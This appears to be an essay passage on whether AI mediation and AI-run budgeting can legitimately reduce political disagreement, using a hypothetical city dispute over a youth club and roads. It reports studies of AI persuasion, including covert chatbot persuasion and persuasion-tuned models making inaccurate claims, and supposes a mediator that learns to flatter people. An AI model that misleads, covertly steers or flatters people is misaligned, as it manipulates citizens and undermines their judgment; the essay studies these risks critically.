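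Agonists have less reason to object to Polis than to the Habermas Machine, because Polis also shows where people disagree. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes a face-to-face event that organizers built around the statements that had divided the groups. But a council could just as easily act on the shared statements and set aside the rest. The tenants would then get an evening gym but still lose their club.

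### Arguing with one person at a time

The third method is to change what people believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, put the average reduction across nine trials at 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But conspiracy theories are largely about facts, so these trials are weak evidence on whether AI can settle conflict about ends.

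Larger experiments have since covered ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the strongest models moved people about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

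In these experiments, giving the model personal information so it could tailor its arguments to each listener added less than half a point of persuasion, although many people had expected AI to persuade this way. Larger models were more persuasive, but the way developers trained and instructed a model often mattered more than its size. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

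Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 such claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but training a model purely to persuade would still push it toward inaccuracy. A tenant can't check 25 claims about road safety and youth crime in nine minutes. If she adopts the homeowners' view because of false claims, the disagreement has shrunk without either side learning much.

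*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuasion has sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on stated opinions.

A smaller gap between two groups does not show who changed their minds. Hackenburg's models pushed everyone towards one position. In the city, the same technique could close the gap either by persuading the tenants to support the roads or by persuading the homeowners to support the club. Velez and colleagues tested a more even-handed kind of persuasion, in which the AI argued against whatever each person already believed. If it succeeded, the two groups would move towards each other.

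Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue covertly with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

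The covert method failed mostly for lack of opportunity. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which pay people to discuss a political topic, probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies.

This is less reassuring about AI rule than about everyday chatbots. A mother who asks the system that runs the city's budget why the youth club has closed starts the kind of conversation in which AI persuades well, so the system wouldn't need to slip the club into a conversation about holidays. She might trust it less than a neutral chatbot, knowing that it made the decision, but the experiments didn't test this, because none of them gave the AI any power over the person it was talking to.

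### What the measurements miss

Most of these studies count movement on an opinion scale as success. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, point out that the same move, from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration, could mean that someone reconsidered, got tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative. They add that some moral disputes have no principled middle ground, so moving towards the midpoint isn't necessarily an improvement. Their prototype presents the user with a serious opposing view to help her clarify her values, not to make her more moderate.

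In *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the tests of the Habermas Machine measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without measuring that, he argues, nobody can tell whether the machine helps people engage with their opponents or just finds wording that hides the tension. He warns that it could become a "consensus machine", especially if people assume that a machine's statements are neutral and stop questioning them.

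An agonist would also want to know whether participants came to treat each other as adversaries. An earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), measured something close to this. One person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested wordings for messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. Both people became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views, and neither side's policy positions changed. So AI can make opponents more tolerant without resolving their disagreement, which is almost exactly what agonists say they want.

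In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), the political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine's design embodies a very narrow idea of deliberation. Participants write twice and rank twice, always alone, and the machine does everything else. The designers had an AI model generate the questions from a list they had written, then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Parties, unions and other organizations have no place in the process, so citizens take part only as separate individuals. Critics of this kind argue that such tools depoliticize conflict between groups by turning it into a task of finding acceptable words.

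The complaint about the questions is fairly weak, and Palomo Hernández concedes that people could use the system on topics they chose themselves. He is more persuasive about the lack of argument between participants. If a homeowner writes that the club attracts trouble, a tenant cannot ask him how he knows. She sees only a statement that already includes his opinion, perhaps reworded as "concerns over safety". She can criticize that wording, but her criticism goes to the machine, and he may never have to answer it.

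He also argues that the system treats agreement as a necessary result, so a discussion that ends in irreconcilable positions counts as a failure. Like White, he denies that Habermas demands consensus, and he thinks the designers misread Habermas on this point.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply to criticisms like these. They define "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. It could be a statement of shared values or take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Citing Mouffe, they suggest that AI mediation could bring out legitimate differences that the whole group recognizes. It might also produce meta-consensus, in which people accept an outcome because the process was fair. The system's statements are proposals that participants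 can reject.

This reply answers the charge that AI mediation has to end in agreement. It doesn't fully answer the charge against the system DeepMind tested, because its developers trained it to write statements people would endorse. A statement such as "we agree about the gym and disagree about the roads" might win endorsement, and participants may have read some of the system's statements that way. But the main results concern how strongly people endorsed a statement and whether their opinions converged, and neither would show that a group had come to understand its disagreement better.

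The 2026 article accepts part of Sætra's criticism, agreeing that people who never meet can't easily build trust or empathy. It leaves open whether a proposal can last without them. In the article's favour, participants in the 2024 experiments mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, because it chooses whichever statement has the highest average predicted agreement. That describes a 2022 predecessor. The 2024 version uses rankings, and this can change the winner. Suppose the second model had scored the three statements about the youth club out of ten:

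| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenant | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Each homeowner | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Shopkeeper | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total for all five | 30 | 19 | 28 |

If the system adds up the scores, A wins because the tenants feel strongly about it, but if it uses the rankings, which haven't changed, C wins. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues give a good reason to prefer rankings, which is that adding up scores assumes one person's 10 means the same as another's and may reward people who exaggerate. But someone who thinks a family about to lose its only youth club should count for more than a driver who loses four minutes has a reason to prefer scores. Palomo Hernández named the wrong rule, but he is right that the choice of a rule is political, and premise 2 applies to that choice.

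The developers hope to involve far more than five people. They imagine splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The developers admit that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements, and that checking a summary of a thousand opinions is hard. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement and found a related trade-off. No method was best at both representing everyone and giving a policymaker something to act on.

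Minority objections could also be lost before the final statement. If the city seated its 10,000 residents at random in groups of ten, each of the forty descendants would have less than a 4% chance of sitting with another. Almost all of them would be alone among nine people who had never heard their objection, which would then have to make it through several rounds of summary.

One response is to let people draft policies themselves and use AI only to inform them. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, while a model predicted how 90 people it had interviewed would react. Some students could also hear recordings of those people explaining their views. These students reported understanding other perspectives better, and their statements acknowledged more of them. The study is small, and listening to recordings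 doesn't restore the missing argument, but the students at least had to work out for themselves what the other side might accept.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments was used to make a real decision. The people who used the Habermas Machine knew that no school or prison would change because of what they wrote, so they had no reason to misstate their views. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. They don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

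Suppose that, among the five residents, the homeowners pretend to prefer keeping the club fully open (A) to the compromise (C). A now beats C by four to one, C still beats B by three to two, and B still beats A by three to two, so each statement loses to another. The Schulze method resolves such cycles by giving priority to the larger victories. Here it eliminates the compromise and leaves A and B tied. If the system breaks the tie at random, the homeowners have exchanged a guaranteed compromise for an even chance of getting everything they wanted.

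An association with a lawyer and a mailing list could think of tactics that two homeowners might not, but DeepMind recruited its participants as individuals, and no committee told them what to write. Nobody outside the group campaigned against the statement it had accepted. The persuasion experiments also left out opponents, since each participant heard from one AI arguing one side. In a real dispute, both sides could afford such a system, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by training it to choose its most convincing replies. Two opposing AIs might cancel out each other's effects, or they might leave people more entrenched than before.

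There is also little evidence about lasting effects. Some persuasion lasts for a month, but the studies of the Habermas Machine measured opinions only before and immediately after the discussions. Finding out more would require a council to promise in advance to carry out whatever statement its residents accepted, and researchers to keep in touch with the residents who fared worst as a result. A tenant who endorsed "three nights a week" after 15 minutes of discussion may feel differently in February, when her children have nowhere to go on the other two nights.

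## When reducing disagreement would be legitimate

Suppose that in February the tenant still stands by "three nights a week", and so does everyone else who endorsed it. The city has less disagreement than it had in the autumn, and the change has lasted. Agonists might still say that the city has lost something it should have kept. Their critics can reply with an argument that claims very little:

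(A) Some political disagreement rests on factual error, on false beliefs about opponents, or on hostility.

(B) Removing such disagreement by giving people reasons they can check respects them as citizens.

(C) An AI system could do this.

Therefore an AI system could reduce disagreement without making the city less democratic.

The argument concerns only conflict that doesn't have to persist, so it doesn't help agonists to answer that some conflict about ends will always remain.

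### Whether the premises hold

Premise A is true, at least for error and false beliefs. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes what other researchers call the "subversion dilemma", in which people who value democracy abandon its rules because they fear that their opponents are about to exploit them. Some homeowners may want renters off the electoral roll only because they think the tenants' committee is planning something similar. If it isn't, the two sides are quarrelling unnecessarily because of a false belief.

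Hostility fits the argument less well. A homeowner who dislikes the tenants because of the rumour that one of them spat at a child can look into it. But if his neighbour has simply come to dislike them, there is no false belief to correct. A heart-warming film might improve her mood, and that could be good, but premise B doesn't cover it because the film wouldn't give her a reason she could check.

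Premise A also leaves open who decides that a disagreement rests on error. A council that wants the roads could treat the tenants' attachment to their club as misinformation. Premise B offers some protection. If the tenants study the crime figures and still want the club, their view didn't depend on a mistake about crime, so the system must not try to change it.

Someone who can check a reason can still judge for herself, which is why premise B is attractive. But a system could steer her using only true, checkable statements, by choosing which ones she sees and in what order. Enríquez and colleagues cite a study in which people felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when they read comments ordered from views like their own to views unlike them. They suggest that AI could adjust such features for each participant. That seems risky, because a system that learned which order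 makes people feel fairly treated could make them feel that way even when the procedure was unfair. Disclosure alone wouldn't prevent this because, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works.

Using premise B to defend systems that aim at agreement has a further problem. Suppose tenants and homeowners both want the school gym open in the evenings, and both believe this would cost nothing. But the school would need a second caretaker, and the money would have to come from the club or the roads. A system that respected the residents' judgment would tell them this, even though it would give them something new to disagree about. A system that aimed at agreement would have a reason to leave the error alone, because it unites them, and to correct only errors that divide people. So premise B supports correcting errors whether or not doing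 so brings people closer together. Less disagreement is a poor goal, though it can be a legitimate result of correcting errors.

Premise C is only that an AI *could* do this, and current models plainly can on questions of checkable fact. It is less certain that they would do it reliably. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that language models' summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the comments. They also report experiments in which people thought a chatbot that flattered and agreed with them was unbiased and one that contradicted them was biased, although both were equally slanted. A resident therefore can't tell from her own impression whether a system is treating her fairly.

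One way to reduce the danger is to have the AI supply no information. In an experiment by Enríquez, a model only asked people to set out the arguments for their own view. Extreme positions softened, apparently because people thought more about how others saw the matter, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. This method avoids introducing false claims but doesn't correct any, so it isn't quite what premise B describes. A softer position also isn't necessarily a better one, since votes for women was an extreme position in most countries in 1900.

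The argument succeeds within these limits. Agonists should accept that a city can lose some disagreement without becoming less democratic. Premise 3 of their own case gives them no reason to deny this, because a tenant who has changed her mind for reasons she has checked remains free to change it back.

### Discovered and generated agreement

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers agreement from AI that generates it. A system discovers agreement when it finds a view that people had already expressed without knowing that others shared it. It generates agreement when it writes a new statement and gets people to endorse it. They favour discovery because they think it supports people's own deliberation, whereas generating agreement may replace that deliberation.

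In the city, most people in all three groups wanted the gym open in the evenings before any software counted them, so the software could discover that wish. But nobody had proposed keeping the club open three nights a week and resurfacing the worst stretches of road until the system drafted that plan.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. Human mediators also draft compromises, and people don't usually think less of a peace treaty when neither side wrote the first draft. If the five residents know that a machine wrote the proposal and can reject it, they are still making the decision. Discovery also involves choices, such as how to divide people into groups.

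Discovered agreement differs from generated agreement because a claim to have discovered it can be false. If the council announces that residents in every group want the gym open, anyone can repeat the count with different software and see whether the result holds. A generated proposal doesn't describe what people thought beforehand, so it can be wise or foolish but not false in that way. The main abuse is to present generated agreement as discovered. If the council said that "residents want the club open three nights a week", it would be presenting a proposal that five people accepted after 15 minutes as the will of the city, and a tenant who opposed it would seem to be opposing her neighbours.

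### Agreeing on what may be disputed

The choice between consensus and conflict looks less stark once it is clear what people are supposed to agree about. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, separate agreement about values, about beliefs and about preferences, meaning what to do. Each has a counterpart at a higher level, a meta-consensus, in which people accept that a value, belief or option is legitimate without agreeing on how to rank it. In the dispute over the youth club, the possibilities look like this:

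| | Simple consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The club matters more than shorter drives | A city may reasonably care about both |
| Beliefs | The club reduces crime | Both forecasts of its effect on crime are credible |
| Preferences | Keep the club open five nights a week | The choice is between five nights, three nights and closure |

Dryzek and Niemeyer's own example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. One group, whom they call pragmatists, wanted to keep the road open because they cared most about access for an isolated community, believed the road provided it, and saw no clear evidence of environmental damage. But tourists used the road more than the community did. A pragmatist who learned this might change her mind about the road without giving up anything she valued, which would reduce disagreement. Someone who cared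 most about the forest might accept that access was a legitimate concern and still campaign to close the road, which would make the disagreement more civil but not reduce it.

Agonists need some meta-consensus too, as Dryzek and Niemeyer argue. Mouffe thinks democrats should challenge differences that involve subordination. This means judging the content of people's claims, so her limits on debate must go beyond polite behaviour and fair procedures. Her conflictual consensus on liberty and equality looks very much like a meta-consensus about values. She would add that power influenced which values it includes. Dryzek and Niemeyer can mostly accept this, since they ask people to examine what a meta-consensus contains and how it came about.

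The last row of the table needs the closest examination, because if everyone agrees that the choice is between two routes for the hill road, people who think the city shouldn't build there at all have lost before the debate begins. But the kind of agreement in the first row could help the descendants of the people in the burial ground. The welfare measure had no place for a duty to the dead. A mediator would have helped the descendants by getting homeowners to accept that duty as a serious reason, even if they ranked it below a faster drive. That kind of AI mediation would add to the disputes that the city recognizes.

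Tessler and colleagues hope for a meta-consensus in which people accept an outcome because the process was fair. That is different from respecting their opponents' values, because a tenant can accept a fair vote and still find the homeowners' values contemptible.

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, pair meta-consensus with a second ideal, "inter-subjective rationality". Roughly, people who agree about the relevant values and beliefs should also agree about what to do, and people who disagree about them should reach different conclusions. This suggests a way to check an AI mediator's work. If tenants and homeowners endorse the same budget while their values and beliefs are as far apart as before, their agreement needs explaining. They may have made a deal, which is respectable, or the wording may have hidden their differences.

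### Choosing agreement as the target

Agonists have a reply that applies even to a polite and accurate system. The writer HennyGe Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), argues that an AI system must optimize for something, and that "to optimize is to choose". A system built to find agreement favours some values over others before anyone uses it, because democracy leaves open whether politics should aim at agreement. The people who make that choice are not elected. Those who lose by it may be able to inspect the code, but Wichers points out that this doesn't mean they can contest the choice. She calls the problem "categorical" and denies that a better objective or more careful training could solve it.

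Her example of a good use of AI in politics is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters before the 2026 lower house election and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. The chatbot helped Team Mirai find a sizable minority who doubted the cut was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. The party decided to represent them and won 11 seats. AI brought a neglected disagreement into the election, and politicians had to defend what they did with it.

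But Team Mirai's chatbot embodied choices too. Its published code included a list of blocked terms that limited what it would say on some issues, and it ran on a model whose limits another company had set. If every choice of target by people who aren't on the ballot is illegitimate, Wichers has to reject this chatbot and also the random selection used for citizens' assemblies, which, as she says herself, rests on assumptions about who counts as representative. Every procedure favours something, and majority voting favours options that just over half the voters like, even if the others hate them.

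So a system is objectionable if people who dislike its target can't change it, not because it has a target. Wichers comes close to this view when she praises democracy for letting people who lose a decision challenge it later. She also says that the Habermas Machine, unlike a citizens' assembly, doesn't leave the final judgment to political actors, but nothing in its design makes its statements binding. A council could vote on them just as it votes on an assembly's recommendations.

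The natural answer to her is to let people vote on the target. Tessler and colleagues point out that the rule their system uses to combine people's rankings is easy to see and separate from the rest of the system, so a city could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. They also describe how the public helped change another algorithm's objective. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question the system that allocated donated kidneys according to patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older patients or ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of consultation with patients and doctors, a new algorithm weighed ten factors, and both groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, and after that long today's teenagers by the river would be in their thirties.

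Palomo Hernández takes two requirements for this answer from Habermas. Reflexivity means that people can contest the procedure as well as the topic, and fallibility means that they treat every result as something they may later find to be wrong. A city could meet both by letting residents reopen the target every spring and the budget every autumn. The vote on the target would need a procedure of its own, which someone would also have to choose. The same is true of elections, and it does no great harm if each rule comes up for challenge at some point.

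A more serious problem is that a vote on the target may not control the system. The models that draft the statements and predict people's reactions get their behavior from training, and that behavior doesn't always carry over to new situations. Residents could vote for a mediator that respects minorities and get one that does so mainly in situations like those its developers had tested. They would have to check its behavior as well as its instructions.

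Wichers also claims that a system which optimizes for consensus will smooth away dissent. That depends on what it optimizes. Suppose the system has three draft statements for the five residents. All five endorse the first, which says that the city should look after its young people and its roads. Four endorse the second, the three-night compromise. Four also endorse the third, which says that the group agrees about the gym and disagrees about the club, and gives each side's reasons. A system that simply maximizes endorsement picks the first statement, which is useless. But if a statement qualifies only when every resident confirms that it includes her main objection, the system has to pick the third, so it keeps the dissent while still optimizing.

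Under this rule, one stubborn resident could disqualify every draft, and a model trained to win confirmations might learn to flatter people into giving them. The rule also does nothing for anyone outside the group. But it shows that the problem doesn't arise in every case. Wichers is still right that somebody chose the rule, and that the people who live with the results need a way to replace it.

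### Whether good mediation supports AI rule

A defence of AI mediation doesn't justify AI rule, which needs its own arguments. Even if an AI can legitimately talk people out of their mistakes, and does it better than any councillor, premise B still counts against letting it settle their remaining disagreements. Giving a tenant reasons respects her because she can weigh them and say no. Under AI rule she may get the same reasons, just as clear and easy to check, but the club closes whether or not they convince her.

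The best-known argument on the other side concerns opacity. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government organized around algorithms that shape and limit how people take part. The term is broader than AI rule, since it includes systems with human supervisors. He sets aside the common worry that such systems collect data in secret and concentrates on the worry that people can't understand them. His argument runs:

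1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks that a government which coerces its citizens owes them more than a rough idea of what its systems are for. They must be able to examine the factors behind a decision and dispute them, though they needn't follow every calculation. He compares knowing only a system's purpose to working in an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores goods wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves time and shelf room, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions.

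He doubts that human reviewers would solve the problem. Either the reviewers can't follow the system, or they can and everyone else has to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. He isn't satisfied with giving each citizen her own AI assistant either, because somebody else would have to build it and she might end up simply obeying it. He notes that in chess, strong players who teamed up with computers could do worse than weaker ones because they overruled the computer too often.

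Part of this is out of date. A tenant today can ask a language model to explain a budget, test its assumptions and write the case against it, which is far more help than she could have had in 2016. But a new difficulty is that a model's fluent explanation of a decision may not match how the system reached it. Kingsmith (2026), in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, argues that generative AI adds layers of opacity that break the chain of public answerability. Older systems classified and ranked citizens, he says, whereas generative ones build the information environment in which citizens act. If the system that sets the budget also supplies most of what the tenant reads about it, she will find it much harder to check the system's reasons.

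Danaher's first premise requires both comprehension and participation, though, and agonists should be careful about which one they rely on. Better technology may one day make AI systems easy to understand, but that wouldn't let anyone take part in the decisions. The city could publish every line of its budget system's calculations in language a twelve-year-old could follow, and the tenants would still have no vote on the result. An objection based on opacity alone would weaken with each advance in explaining how models work.

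Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises a different objection to the argument. He agrees that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads rulers to violate duties they owe the public and rights the public holds against them. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. A councillor who refuses to explain why she closed the club wrongs the tenants because she owes them an explanation, but it is much less clear that a machine owes anybody anything. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds for their objections.

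But a council still has these duties when it buys software. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they make decisions about, covering both what they find out and what they do with it, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, the councillors who gave the budget to a system that nobody could question may have wronged the tenants, even if the system can't wrong anyone.

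That reply works as long as some human still counts as the decision-maker, and the more complete AI rule becomes, the harder it is to find one. An agonist can object that the tenants faced people who owed them an answer under the old council, and that the new law replaced those people with something that, if Volkov is right, owes them nothing. This objection is one of the new grounds Volkov asks for, and it doesn't rely on opacity. It also fits White's demand that the people who benefit from a norm answer for it themselves.

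### Sætra's magical box

Sætra, who warned in 2024 that the Habermas Machine could become a consensus machine, had earlier made one of the more careful cases for AI in government, in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box", which takes goals and limits from people and returns policies that achieve the goals much better than human experts can. Rigorous tests find no major errors, but nobody can work out how the box reasons. He gives three premises for using it: a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, which politics exists to find; it should adopt the policies that do best by those values; and in some areas AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

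Sætra then considers five objections. People may need political activity to live well, and they may not accept a government they have no part in. Machines may lack the morality that political decisions require. Nobody can fully control what they can't understand, and it is unclear whom to blame when a machine decides badly. He answers mostly by comparing AI with government as it is. Few citizens take much part in politics now, and politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. People could judge the AI by its results, and a human council could supervise it and take responsibility. His conclusion depends on having controls and a backup in case the system fails or people want less of it, and on citizens keeping democratic control over society's values and direction.

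The comparison with existing government is fair, and agonists who forget how little say a night-shift cleaner has today should take it seriously. Sætra suggests that more people might take part if politics were only about fundamental values, because these are easier to understand than tax law. Everyone would be equally free to join that debate and "equally deprived of participation in policy formation", but sharing the deprivation equally won't do much to reassure an agonist.

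The problem is the division between values and policies. Almost everyone in the city accepts fairness and prosperity as values, but residents disagree about how much more a benefit to a tenant should count than a benefit to a homeowner, and the choice between the club and the roads depends on the answer. If citizens settle only the fundamental values, the box has to set this weight, and so decides the policy. If citizens set the weight too, they will have to argue about the club and the roads to do so, which is ordinary politics with the box doing the calculations. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, but he doesn't explain how values and policies can then be kept separate.

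Judging the box by its results has the same difficulty. If the welfare score rises every year for five years, homeowners will call that success, and tenants will say the score measures the wrong thing. Sætra says he would welcome AI technocracy if it made government more efficient and left the rest of political life as it was. But closing a youth club affects more than the efficiency of government.

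Sætra's defence is explicitly hypothetical, and he didn't think that the AI of 2020 could do the job. In a later Pondering AI interview, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that government always contains some technocracy and some democracy, but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

### Five conditions and two budgets

These arguments suggest when an AI may reduce disagreement, and how far it may go. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) thinks the power that people exercise through algorithms can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to those with the authority to use it. The following conditions cover procedures and authority, but they can't guarantee good ends, which people will go on disputing.

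1. *Checkable reasons.* People can test the system's claims with help from someone who doesn't run it. This comes directly from premise B.
2. *No hidden steering.* The operator discloses what the system aims at, and opponents can show people what it left out. Steering can be accidental. Wichers describes research by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall, who found that five major chatbots kept recommending the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, although more moderate parties held similar positions. The models could read that party's website and newspaper, while most big news outlets had blocked them.
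3. *The right to go on disagreeing.* Someone who has considered the reasons and remains unconvinced can refuse without penalty, and her objection stays on the record in her own words.
4. *Reversibility.* People can undo both the decision and the choice of target, and the city keeps enough skill to manage without the system.
5. *Human decision.* People whom voters can remove make the choice, and they can add options as well as pick from a list. Santibáñez Guerrero (2024), in *Algoritmos, política y el problema de la transformación de la democracia*, observes that the algorithms governments use today mostly give officials a finite set of alternatives. Whoever draws up that set has already made part of the decision.

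The first case is the original budget system with every improvement its defenders could ask for. It publishes its calculations, outside testers find no steering, residents campaign against it freely, and the council can repeal the law by a simple majority, but the budget still takes effect in January without a vote.

This version meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third. The mother by the river can say what she likes, but her refusal never counts against the closure of the club. To get the club back, she has to persuade a majority to abolish the whole system, including the forecasts that everyone finds useful, and many people who agree with her about the club won't support that. Reversibility is also weaker, because the law lets the council undo everything at once but not any single decision. The system fails the fifth condition outright.

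In the second version, the system collects residents' views, reports where they already agree, and corrects mistakes on all sides, including the one about the caretaker. It drafts a compromise and attaches the objections that remain. The council then debates the draft item by item, changes whatever it wants, and votes. This version can meet all five conditions, so an agonist has no good reason to oppose it, even though it may well leave the city with less disagreement than before.

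The arrangement can also decay. After six years the councillors may have stopped reading the objections, and may answer every complaint by saying that the residents agreed. The system would then in effect be settling the budget, which is AI rule. One way to check is to ask a councillor why the club gets three nights and not five, and see whether she can defend the choice without mentioning the system. This is a better test than counting how often the council changes the draft, because a low count might only mean that the drafts are good.

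A defender of AI rule may say that the fifth condition assumes what agonists want to prove. If people can check the reasons for a law, keep objecting to it and repeal it, a human decision might seem to add only somebody to blame. But checkable reasons don't settle how much the tenants' benefits should count. Several answers are defensible, so whoever picks one makes a choice that the reasons didn't force, and the tenants need that choice to be made by a person they can try to persuade or replace in office.

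An arrangement can also be hard to judge when it meets some of the conditions but not others. In 2018, as Santibáñez Guerrero recounts, a man stood for mayor of Tama, in Tokyo, on a promise to obey an AI's decisions without exception. He came third, with 4,013 votes. If he had won, the voters would have authorized the arrangement and could have ended it at the next election. Agonists could hardly call his campaign illegitimate. But until that election, nobody could have persuaded him to depart from the AI's decisions, because he had promised to obey them.
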